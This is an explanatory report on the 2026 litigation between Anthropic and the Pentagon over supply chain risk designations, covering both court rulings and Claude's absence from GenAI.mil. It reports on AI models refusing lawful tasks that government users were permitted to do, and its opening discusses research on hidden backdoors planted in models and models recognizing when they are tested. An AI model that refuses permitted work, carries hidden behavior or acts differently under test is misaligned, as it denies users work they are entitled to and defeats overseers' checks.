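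In studies of this problem published in 2025 and 2026, researchers planted hidden behavior in models and challenged others to find it. Investigators who could only prompt the model often failed. Those who could also examine its internal workings or training data generally did better, but their methods still miss some hidden behavior and sometimes raise false alarms. Some models can also recognize that they are being tested, so good behavior during a test is less reassuring. None of this work has produced a dependable way to show that a large model contains no hidden behavior.

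The Pentagon is therefore right that passing its tests does not prove Claude is safe, but the same is true of ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, which it has put on GenAI.mil. Trusting a company's leaders solves only part of the problem, because a rogue employee or a foreign spy could plant a backdoor without their knowledge. Excluding Anthropic does not improve the checks on the other suppliers. If the Pentagon took the danger of backdoors seriously, it would want to examine the internals and training data of every supplier's models. It could also give the same task to models from several companies, since they are unlikely to share a hidden flaw.

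### Refusals that come from training

Claude is more likely to refuse a lawful task openly than to sabotage it in secret. The Washington appeals court gave the possibility of open refusal much more weight than the San Francisco judge did. It noted that Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic also trains the model on a written "constitution" whose principles include respect for "individual privacy and political freedom". The appeals court wrote that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion".

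The argument about training is stronger than the one about a kill switch, because training happens before delivery and requires no access afterwards. A model that has learned to value privacy might refuse to analyze Americans' location records even if Pentagon lawyers had approved the work. Nobody at Anthropic would have to intend that result or even know about it.

Refusals are also much easier to test for than sabotage. A tester can see when a model declines a request, and the Pentagon already tests models on the kinds of tasks it has in mind. If Claude refused too many of them, the Pentagon could reject that version or ask for changes. Tests cannot cover every wartime situation, so Harlow had some reason to worry about a refusal when lives were at stake. But all the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon needs to check for this whichever company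 it buys from.

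## Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? The San Francisco ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled on 27 August 2026 that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it. She struck down the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on private companies dealing with Anthropic, and she barred federal agencies from carrying out Trump's order to stop using the company's products. She could not rule on the Section 4713 designation because that law sends challenges to the federal appeals court in Washington.

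Lin gave several separate reasons for her decision. The one about the government's motive is the most open to argument, while her findings on Section 3252 and the skipped procedures are harder to dispute.

### From the complaint to the temporary order

Anthropic sued the Pentagon and 17 other federal bodies on 9 March. It made five claims:

- The government had retaliated against it for its speech, violating the First Amendment.
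- It had penalized the company without notice or a hearing, violating the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process.
- Hegseth's ban and designation violated the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts set aside agency decisions that are unlawful or badly reasoned.
- The agencies that cut off Claude had imposed sanctions without legal authority, which the APA also forbids.
- Trump had exceeded his powers as president.

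On 26 March Lin granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts until the judge decides the case. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) barred the agencies from carrying out Trump's directive and the Pentagon from enforcing Hegseth's directive or the Section 3252 designation. Anthropic had to post a $100 bond. Each agency kept every lawful option it had on 27 February, before the two posts. Lin wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026).

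Lin delayed the order for seven days so that the government could ask a higher court to suspend it. Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026) reported that the government appealed on 2 April to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The government never asked for an emergency suspension. Later that month Lin refused to pause her case during the appeals, according to Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026).

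### A decision without a trial

In June both sides asked for summary judgment, which lets a judge decide a case without a trial if there is no genuine dispute over any fact that could change the result. The judge must draw reasonable inferences in favor of the side opposing the request. This standard is hard to meet for a claim about motive, because people often disagree about why an official acted.

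The government had offered little evidence. Its official record for the designation consisted mainly of the Michael memo, the paperwork that followed it, and two declarations that Michael wrote after Anthropic sued. According to Parloff's live notes, Lin said at the 30 July hearing that the record was largely the one she had seen in March and that the government's position had, if anything, got worse.

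### The retaliation claim

To win on retaliation, Anthropic had to prove three things:

1. It had engaged in speech or other activity that the Constitution protects.
2. The government's response would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing.
3. The protected activity was a substantial motivating factor in that response.

The government argued that Anthropic had only refused a contract term, and that publicizing the refusal did not make it protected speech. Lin answered that Amodei had been discussing how far the government should use advanced AI, which is a matter of public concern. She relied on *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), in which the Supreme Court recognized that contract negotiations can involve subjects of great public importance. Her answer covers Amodei's essay, interview and public statement well, but it leaves open whether the government was punishing those statements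 or the refusal to sign.

The government did not dispute the second part of the test. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people working in AI wrote that the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks.

Lin relied on the government's own words as evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had listed its conduct in the press in a memo giving his reasons for calling it a threat. Trump and Hegseth both wrote that Anthropic had tried to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took this to mean public pressure, since the private talks had been polite. That reading is debatable, because Trump complained about Anthropic's terms of service and Hegseth about a veto, and both concern the contract. Still, Anthropic only had to show that its speech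 was a substantial factor, and Michael's memo is strong evidence of that.

### Would the government have done the same anyway?

Once Anthropic had proved those three points, the government had to show that it would have taken the same measures, not just that it could have, even without any wish to retaliate.

The government's lawyers said that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without speaking publicly. They pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years and that the government acted only after he turned down its terms. They also asked why the Pentagon would have kept negotiating after his public statements if it had wanted to punish Anthropic for them.

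Lin rejected this for three reasons. The lawyers had said elsewhere that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what its contract allowed, and she took this as a concession that signing would not have saved the company. She also noted that the two limits had been in force for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling Anthropic untrustworthy, and that Hegseth threatened the designation only after the dispute reached the press. Finally, she thought the continuing talks showed that Michael was quietly working toward a deal while Hegseth and Trump made a public example of the company.

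The supposed concession is the weakest of these reasons. The ultimatum Hegseth gave at the 24 February meeting suggests that signing would have prevented the designation, at least for a while. It also makes the timing weaker evidence. Lin stressed that the government acted the day after Amodei's public statement, but Hegseth had set that date two days before the statement. Amodei's essay and interview were already public when the meeting took place, but Lin recorded no complaint from Hegseth about them there.

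In his memo, Michael claims that Anthropic's terms alone made it a supply chain risk, which helps the government. But the government had to prove that speech made no difference, so his complaint about the company's publicity badly hurts the government's case. Lin's conclusion is reasonable, but an appeals court could decide that the ultimatum raised a factual question that requires a trial.

### The government as a customer

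The government also asked for the more lenient test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). Under *Pickering*, courts weigh a public employee's right to speak against the government's interest in running its operations, and later cases extended the test to contractors. Harlow, the government's lawyer, argued that the Pentagon had acted as a dissatisfied customer.

Lin found that the measures went well beyond what a customer does. A customer who stops buying from Anthropic cannot forbid other companies to buy from it. Harlow conceded that *Pickering* does not cover actions outside the contractual relationship. Harlow would not answer yes or no when Lin asked whether ending a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

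She added that the government would lose under *Pickering* too. Trump's order covered agencies with no part in national security, and Hegseth's covered business unrelated to the military, so neither was a sensible response to the risk of a corrupted model in a weapons system.

Harlow argued more persuasively that officials may treat speech as evidence of what a company intends. If an executive announced a plan to disable military software, for example, the Pentagon should not have to ignore it. But Amodei's criticism showed only that he disagreed with the Pentagon, which is very weak evidence that the company intended sabotage.

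The Ninth Circuit may look closely at this part of the ruling. Earlier in 2026, in *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*, it held that hostile remarks in talking points accompanying an executive order did not prove retaliation, because the president would have issued the order anyway. Lin found that case different because Trump and Hegseth had put the hostile language in the orders themselves.

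### The missing notice and hearing

Although Anthropic had no right to a Pentagon contract, it had a right to compete for one. Under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, the government generally owes a company due process if it damages the company's reputation and also takes away a legal right like this. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), the Supreme Court applied the idea to a law that let officials publicly name people as excessive drinkers and bar shops from selling them liquor.

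The government replied that Anthropic's reputation could not have suffered much because its revenue had kept growing, and that some agencies had not yet cut the company off when Lin intervened. But the revenue reports dated from April and June, after she had blocked the measures. She also thought the orders should be judged by what they required, not by how quickly each agency obeyed.

The harder question was whether a hearing afterwards would have been enough, since Anthropic could ask the Pentagon to reconsider and could sue, as it did. Courts accept later hearings in emergencies, such as when a terrorist group might move its money before officials can freeze it. Lin found no emergency here, and Hegseth's six-month transition period makes one implausible. Nine days before her ruling, the Washington appeals court had held in *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense* that the Pentagon should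 have given a company notice and a chance to respond before labeling it a "Chinese military company".

The government's lawyers also pointed out that Section 3252 lets the Pentagon limit what it discloses about a designation. But they had filed the entire record on the court's public docket, so secrecy had not been the obstacle to notifying Anthropic. Anthropic had known since 24 February that Hegseth might designate it, but it learned the factual grounds only after it sued, too late to correct the memo's main technical mistake.

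### The definition in Section 3252

In 2010 Congress passed the law that became Section 3252 because it worried that a global technology industry left military networks open to attack. A Senate committee wrote of suppliers introducing "counterfeit or malicious code". The Pentagon's instructions, issued two years later, described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". As of September 2026, Anthropic was the only American company to have received the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

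Lin read the law as covering covert acts, not open insistence on contract terms. The government can answer that it feared an undisclosed guardrail in a later version of Claude, which would be covert. The law also uses the word "risk", so the Pentagon does not have to wait for an attack.

Lin accepted that she owed the Pentagon deference, but thought a secretary who could act on distrust alone could designate any supplier that was stubborn or asked awkward questions. The law also requires the exclusion to be "necessary", and she did not think it was, because the Pentagon could have removed Claude through ordinary purchasing rules with Anthropic's help.

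Under this finding by Lin, the designation would be unlawful even if Hegseth sincerely feared Anthropic and cared nothing about its public statements. The government would therefore need to win on more than the First Amendment claim to restore the designation.

The legality of Hegseth's ban on commercial activity was easier to decide, because the government admitted that no law authorized it. Its lawyers argued that Hegseth could not have meant to exceed his authority, and asked Lin to treat the ban as having no legal effect. But Hegseth had never withdrawn it, and in March the lawyers had refused to agree to an order against it. Law firms were already advising military contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. Lin noted that the Pentagon could enforce the ban quietly by denying new contracts to companies that ignored it.

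### The steps Hegseth skipped

Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must decide in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". He must also tell congressional committees which measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth signed a statement repeating the law's wording and sent Congress six identical letters that discussed no alternatives. The closest thing to an explanation was a sentence in one of Michael's later declarations saying that the Pentagon had considered alternatives.

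The Pentagon's regulations also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it instead. He explained that his office had taken over supply chain assessments for AI after a reorganization in 2025. His office may well have known more about AI, but the Pentagon had not changed the regulation. Michael was also negotiating the contract at the time, so he had more at stake in the dispute than the under secretary for intelligence did.

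The government's lawyers called these errors harmless because there was "no doubt about the Secretary's commitment to his course of action". They were probably right that Hegseth would have ignored a list of alternatives. But a court can excuse such an error only if it clearly did not affect the decision, and Lin would not assume that better information could never have changed his mind. Accepting their argument would have made the safeguards weakest against officials who had already decided what to do.

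### Signs of pretext

Lin also concluded that the official reasons were probably not the real ones. Hegseth had ordered the designation before Michael wrote the risk analysis, and signed the designation only four days after his post. The only supporting document from before the order was a vendor's preliminary report on Anthropic, dated 26 February, two days after the ultimatum. Lin found no evidence in it of the risks Michael described.

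The government replied that officials may begin with a preferred outcome, as the Supreme Court accepted in *Biden v. Texas* (2022). In that case, however, the agency spent six weeks reconsidering a question it had already studied. Lin thought Anthropic's case was closer to *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Court rejected the official explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because that explanation did not match the evidence of how officials had decided.

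She also treated the government's changing account of how Anthropic could interfere with Claude as evidence. Michael's "very close" email and the government's interest in Mythos strengthened her suspicion, but she wrote that she would have reached the same result on the APA claim without the email. That makes the ruling easier to defend on appeal, because the email was not in the Pentagon's official record and an appeals court might decide she should not have considered it.

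### What Anthropic lost

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Anthropic had argued that neither Congress nor the Constitution allowed him to order every agency to drop a supplier, but it mentioned the relevant purchasing laws only in passing. Under *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), showing that a president went beyond a statute does not by itself prove a constitutional violation. Losing this claim made little practical difference to Anthropic, since Lin blocked Trump's order on other grounds. But a future president might be able to issue a similar order without the insults and with proper notice.

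Anthropic also lost part of its case against the other agencies. The Executive Office of the President, the Federal Reserve Board, the Social Security Administration and the National Endowment for the Arts had done nothing to carry out Trump's order. Five more had taken only interim steps, as far as the record showed, so Lin ruled for them on the claim about unauthorized sanctions. The government said all the agencies were just doing "internal IT housekeeping", but many of them had announced that they were acting on the president's instructions.

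| Claim | Anthropic won against | Anthropic lost against |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation and due process | The Pentagon and 13 other agencies | The four bodies that took no action |
| Hegseth's ban and the Section 3252 designation | The Pentagon and Hegseth | No one |
| Unauthorized sanctions | The Pentagon, Treasury, State, Homeland Security, Energy, the General Services Administration, the Office of Personnel Management, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Housing Finance Agency | Health and Human Services, Commerce, Veterans Affairs, the Securities and Exchange Commission, NASA and the four bodies that took no action |
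| The president's powers | No one | All defendants |

### What the court ordered

In a separate order granting the relief, Lin declared that the measures had violated the First Amendment, the Due Process Clause and the APA, and barred the government from implementing or enforcing the directives, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. She canceled the designation, Hegseth's ban on commercial activity and other agencies' steps to carry out Trump's order. The government had objected that a court cannot issue a declaration against the president, but Trump was not a defendant, and Lin's order applied to the agencies under him.

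She also sent the designation back to the Pentagon, which may try again if it can do so lawfully. At the July hearing, Parloff reported, Harlow predicted that the Pentagon would fix any defects and reach the same decision, and he wanted the designation to stay in force in the meantime. Mongan, Anthropic's lawyer, did not formally object to sending it back but saw no lawful way for the Pentagon to reissue it. Lin refused to leave it in force because she had found more than procedural mistakes and because the government had shown no harm from five months without it. For the same reason, she denied a request to delay her final order by seven days.

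MeriTalk also reported that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. Anthropic therefore still had no right to a place on GenAI.mil.

Under Lin's ruling, an official may remove Claude because another model suits the work better, but not because Trump ordered it in February. The two kinds of removal look the same from outside. Harlow told Lin in July that the Pentagon was still winding down its use of Anthropic's products and expected to finish by 30 September. He insisted that the government was obeying the March order, and he opposed Anthropic's request for a report on compliance with the final order.

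### The appeals

Fortune (2026) reported the day after the August ruling that the government was expected to fight it. The government's existing appeal in the Ninth Circuit concerns only the temporary order of March. In April the Ninth Circuit put that appeal on hold until the Washington case was over, at the government's request and with Anthropic's agreement. Once that case is over, the government has 21 days to tell the Ninth Circuit what it wants to do.

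Anthropic's request for a rehearing kept the Washington case open into November, according to Krumins and Ligon, and the Ninth Circuit appeal was still open in October. That appeal has probably lost most of its importance. A final injunction normally replaces a temporary one, so the government would need a new appeal to overturn Lin's August decision.

The government ordinarily has 60 days to appeal a ruling like this one, so it had until 26 October. The Clearinghouse's case summary, last revised on 19 October, mentions neither a new appeal nor a suspension of the August order. The government may have appealed in the week after that revision.

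## May the Pentagon bar Anthropic anyway? The Washington appeals ruling

The Pentagon can bar Anthropic for now. On 25 September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Lin had struck down the Section 3252 designation a month earlier, but the two laws define a supply chain risk differently. The majority held that under Section 4713 the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic meant any harm.

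The Section 4713 designation is broad enough to keep Claude off GenAI.mil. It probably isn't the main reason Claude is missing, though, because the Pentagon could have left Claude out without a designation.

### Why the case began in an appeals court

Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Most lawsuits against a federal agency start before a trial judge, but Congress sent challenges under this act straight to the D.C. Circuit. A company has 60 days after receiving notice of its exclusion to file a petition there (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed on 9 March, the same day it sued in San Francisco.

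The appeals judges work from the agency's written record and hear no witnesses. In this case they had almost no earlier decisions to guide them. Lawfare found only one publicly reported use of either supply-chain law before Anthropic's case, and that was in September 2025.

### The refusal to suspend the designation

On 11 March Anthropic asked the court for a stay, which would have suspended the designation until the judges decided the case. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on 8 April. In their order, they called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and, without trying to answer them, compared the harm each side would suffer in the meantime.

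The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could not recover. But Amodei had weakened its case by announcing on 5 March that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of its customers. The judges also quoted his remark to employees that the public saw Anthropic "as the heroes", and a trade article suggesting that turning down the Pentagon's $200 million was excellent marketing. They concluded that Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", whereas a stay would have judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

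The order overstates one harm that a stay would have done to the Pentagon. The judges wrote that a stay would force the military to prolong its dealings with "an unwanted vendor". A stay would have stopped the Pentagon from enforcing the designation, but not from ending its own contracts with Anthropic. The concern makes more sense for contractors, who could have kept putting Claude into products they sold to the military. Hegseth had also ordered Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, so the dealings were going to continue for a while even without a stay.

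The judges did agree to hear the case quickly, and they told both sides to answer three questions. Two were about whether the court had the power to hear the case yet, since the law allows review only of specific purchasing actions. The judges must have concluded that it did, because they went on to decide the case. The third was whether Anthropic could affect how its models work before or after delivering them. The law firm Jones Walker pointed out that Lin had already treated the company's lack of access to deployed models as an "unrebutted" fact. The Washington judges also asked about the period before delivery, which raised the issue that later decided much of the case.

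### The argument of 19 May

Reporters made opposite predictions after the May hearing. Courthouse News' *DC Circuit slams Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic as overreach* said the panel appeared likely to find that the Pentagon had exceeded its authority. Bloomberg Government, which proved right, thought Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, doubted they could second-guess Hegseth, and that only Henderson was critical of him.

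Katsas had already set aside the weakest parts of the Pentagon's case. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), he told the courtroom to forget the "crazy rhetoric" and the worry about a real-time kill switch, because the Pentagon would still face an unpredictable model. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, said the main problem was trust, citing a "very real prospect of new red lines" and Anthropic's "increasingly hostile posture" in the negotiations.

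Every supplier's models are unpredictable, but Swingle's point about new red lines was specific to Anthropic. The company had already refused two uses, so the Pentagon had some reason to expect it might refuse a third.

The decision took another four months, partly because a second petition was added to the case. Anthropic had asked Hegseth to reconsider, and he refused on 3 June. The second petition, apparently challenging that refusal, followed. On 24 June the judges combined the two petitions and asked for another round of briefs. According to the docket published by Krumins and Ligon, Henderson would not have asked for the extra briefs.

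### What counts as a risk under Section 4713

Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Rao joined it. Much of it depends on the definition of a supply chain risk. Section 4713 defines this as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise manipulate the product's design or operation to surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate its functioning.

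The majority focused on the words "manipulate" and "deny". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The majority reasoned that this training manipulates the product's design, and that a refusal denies the user one of the product's functions. The judges did not doubt that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions". But they wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an AI news blog's detailed account of both opinions.

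The biggest gap in the Michael memo is that it doesn't explain why an open refusal would lead to secret sabotage. Under this reading, the Pentagon doesn't need to show that it would, because motive doesn't matter and an open restriction counts as much as a hidden one.

Congress's choice of words somewhat supports the majority. Section 3252, the older law, covers the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. In the 2018 law, Congress wrote "any person" instead of "an adversary", and "manipulate" instead of "subvert". Courts usually assume that Congress intends a different meaning when it changes the wording in this way.

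The problem with the majority's definition is its breadth. Every leading AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI, which also runs filters on its classified service, seems to meet the definition at least as easily as Anthropic. The Pentagon would still have to decide that the risk was significant and that excluding the company was necessary, but courts tend to defer to it on those judgments.

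### The evidence and the alternatives

The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude was a risk. It relied on Anthropic's refusal to accept "all lawful uses", occasions when Claude had declined tasks for government users, and the dispute over a military operation abroad. Michael had written that this dispute raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

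Anthropic also told the court that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The judges did not reject this, but answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". That is a fair reply to the suggestion that the military simply keep an old version, but it leaves out the Pentagon's ability to test a new version before using it.

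Reuters quoted the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. That wording confuses a refusal with a shutdown. A user can see a refusal and may be able to work around it, and the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic could cause a shutdown. The worry is still reasonable if a model refuses in the middle of an attack.

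The law also requires the Pentagon to consider less intrusive measures. The majority accepted that Hegseth had preferred "making a clean break" to studying every possible use of Claude by each of the Pentagon's main contractors. This reasoning makes the requirement very easy to meet, because imposing a complete ban is nearly always quicker than working out a narrower one.

### Free speech and notice

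The majority agreed with Anthropic that the First Amendment protects its advocacy on AI safety, including its support for more regulation. But it found that the Pentagon made the designation because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of this advocacy.

Hegseth's ultimatum supports this view. But the majority, as Bot Mutiny reports it, described the speech at issue rather narrowly. Anthropic complained that the Pentagon had punished it for criticizing the Pentagon's own demands, and the majority doesn't fully answer that complaint by finding that officials did not mind Amodei's views on regulation.

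Section 4713 normally requires the Pentagon to notify a company and let it respond before excluding it. Hegseth skipped this step by claiming that the matter was urgent. The majority held that any mistake was harmless. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic a supplementary notice with supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had rejected the reply in June. The majority reasoned that Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge" and could not show that an earlier chance to respond would have helped. It also rejected the constitutional claim, holding that the need for speed allowed the Pentagon to hear Anthropic after excluding it.

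The claim that the error was harmless is the least convincing part of the ruling. By the time Hegseth read Anthropic's reply, he had called his decision final on social media, defended it in two courts and told Congress about it. An official in that position has strong reasons not to change his mind, which is presumably why Congress required notice beforehand. The ruling also seems to conflict with the same court's August decision in *Hesai*, which faulted the Pentagon for giving no advance notice. According to the docket, Anthropic sent the judges a new decision the day after *Hesai* came out, almost certainly *Hesai* itself. But Section 4713 has an exception for urgent cases, so the two rulings may be compatible.

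### Henderson's dissent

Henderson thought Section 4713 did not cover Anthropic's conduct. The definition lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she concluded that it must also mean something intentionally subversive and deceptive. Judges often read lists this way so that a general word at the end doesn't make the specific words before it pointless. She thought Congress had not meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

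She also said any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a national security threat itself.

The majority's best reply is that Congress dropped the word "adversary" when it wrote Section 4713, while Henderson's reading makes that law much closer to Section 3252. But even under her reading, the change to "any person" could extend the law from foreign enemies to, say, an American employee who plants malicious code for money. The law would still require that the person act deceptively.

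In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) largely agreed with Henderson's conclusion. He criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. Henderson's view fits the law's purpose better, but the question is close on the wording alone because the majority can cite the broad language Congress used.

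Krumins and Ligon reverse Henderson's position when they write that she dissented because Anthropic "did" fall within the definition. The passages of her opinion that Bot Mutiny quotes show that she thought it did not, which is also the only view that explains her vote. They probably just left out the word "not".

### Where the two courts disagree

The courts do not conflict on what the two laws mean. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about Section 3252, which it considered a narrower law. Because Congress wrote a different definition of supply chain risk into each law, both courts could be right that the same conduct meets one definition but not the other.

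The courts also accepted much the same facts about the technology. Neither found that Anthropic could interfere with a running copy of Claude. Lin asked for evidence that the company would secretly corrupt a new version, and found none. The Washington majority needed only the undisputed fact that Anthropic decides what each new version will refuse to do.

The two courts do disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Both considered the same ultimatum and the same memo by Michael, but Lin concluded that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's measures, while the Washington majority saw only a contract dispute. Some of the difference arises because Lin was also reviewing Trump's order and Hegseth's ban, with their insults, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the Section 4713 designation. But Lin found that the Pentagon's designation was retaliatory too, so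 the two findings are hard to reconcile.

This could hurt Anthropic if the government appeals Lin's decision. She ruled without a trial, and the government can now point to two appeals judges who read the evidence of motive differently.

The disagreement over notice is partly about deference. Lin saw no emergency, while the majority accepted that the Pentagon needed to move quickly. The majority could also rely on a completed reconsideration, which Lin did not use in her ruling.

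Deference affects nearly everything else in the Washington opinion. The majority wrote that "in our Republic" the president and the secretary of war must decide how to balance the competing risks, as quoted in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lin also said she owed the Pentagon deference, but she expected it to explain its reasoning first, while the majority was willing to supply more of the reasoning itself.

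### Which order kept Claude off GenAI.mil?

When the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to the portal on 31 August, the Section 4713 designation was the only one of the government's four measures against Anthropic still in force. It had applied continuously since early March. Lin had blocked the other three (Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the Section 3252 designation) in March, and she ruled against them on 27 August.

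Section 3252 would have been a poor fit for the portal anyway, because the federal definition of a national security system generally excludes routine administration, such as payroll, logistics and personnel management. The section might fit better if an office used the portal to plan military operations, but nothing suggests that this is the portal's main purpose.

Section 4713 has no such gap. It applies to information technology in general, including cloud services, and expressly covers the processing of controlled unclassified information, which the portal's IL5 rating allows staff to enter. The designation also prevents a cloud company from supplying Claude to the portal with Anthropic as its subcontractor. As the April order made clear, it does not stop the same company from using Claude for customers outside the Pentagon.

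| Measure | Would it keep Claude off GenAI.mil? | On 31 August 2026 | In early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential Directive | Yes | Blocked by Lin | No reported change |
| Hegseth Directive | Yes, by barring the military's contractors and partners from dealing with Anthropic | Struck down | No reported change |
| Section 3252 designation | Probably not | Struck down | No reported change |
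| Section 4713 designation | Yes | In force | In force, with a rehearing request pending |
| "Any lawful use" contract rule | Yes, unless Anthropic drops its two limits | In force | No reported change |
| Pentagon's ordinary choice of supplier | Yes | Available | Available |

The Section 4713 designation is therefore the only one of the four orders that can explain Claude's absence, both in August and now, but it is a weak explanation. Hegseth made the designation and could withdraw it at any time. The National Security Agency also reportedly used Mythos while the designation was in force, which suggests that the designation did not stop officials who really wanted Anthropic's technology.

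Even if the D.C. Circuit had struck down the designation in August as well, Hegseth's January rule would still have required any contract for Claude to include an "any lawful use" clause, and Anthropic would have refused to sign it. The Pentagon had also canceled its existing contracts with the company. Without the January rule, officials could still have decided that three models were enough. The contract dispute is sufficient to explain Anthropic's absence, and the designation mainly adds a legal barrier that the Pentagon would have to remove if it changed its mind.

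Much of the coverage of the portal's expansion overlooked that barrier. The headline of SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026), published three days before the expansion, was wrong for the same reason.

Earlier changes may have added to the confusion. PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reported that after Lin's intervention the administration removed the "stigmatizing labels" from Anthropic and cleared the way for government employees and contractors to keep using Claude. The labels removed cannot have included the Section 4713 designation. When the D.C. Circuit refused the stay in April, MeriTalk correctly reported that contractors still could not use Anthropic's models on defense contracts.

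The September decision changed nothing on the portal itself. It confirmed a designation that the Pentagon had been enforcing for more than six months.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court (en banc). Anthropic argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

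According to the petition, the majority's decision also conflicted with Supreme Court precedent, the D.C. Circuit's own earlier rulings and Lin's decision. The first two matter much more than the third, because full courts rehear cases partly to keep their own law consistent. Lin is a trial judge in California, and the majority had already explained that she was applying a different law.

Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that Leon Panetta, former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the full court to take the case. All had supported Anthropic earlier in the litigation. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, called the decision troubling and said it increased uncertainty for contractors. The association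 had also joined a brief for Anthropic, so it is not a neutral observer, but its members would have to work under the majority's definition.

Full courts rarely agree to rehear a case, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the D.C. Circuit would probably grant Anthropic's petition. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and they don't show how many similar requests the court turned down. Anthropic's case does have several features that make a rehearing more likely, including a dissent, a new legal question and a definition that could affect every company selling software to the government.

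No outlet had reported a decision on the petition by early December 2026. If the full court agrees to rehear the case, it will ordinarily set aside the panel's judgment while it does so. The designation would stay in force unless the judges also suspended it, which the panel refused to do in April. If the court declines, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

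## Effects on Anthropic's government business

Anthropic has lost most of its Pentagon business, but its documented losses are small compared with the billions of dollars it told a court it could lose. Thirteen agencies outside the Pentagon also began cutting off Claude within days of Trump's order, but a month later Judge Lin allowed them to resume using it. The administration never completely stopped dealing with Anthropic. Officials wanted its Mythos model, and on 1 September the commerce secretary said the government trusted the company.

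### Removing Claude from Pentagon systems

The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products on 5 March, two days after Hegseth signed the designation. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, leaders across the department had 180 days to take the products off "all DoW systems and networks" and off the lists and markets that military offices use to buy technology. The ban also covered all defense industry contracts, and officials had to add it to existing contracts as well as new ones.

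The 180-day period for removing Claude ended on 1 September, the day after the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil. The portal had never offered Claude, so it had nothing to remove. But adding Claude alongside ChatGPT and Grok would have meant installing it one day before the deadline for every other office to remove it.

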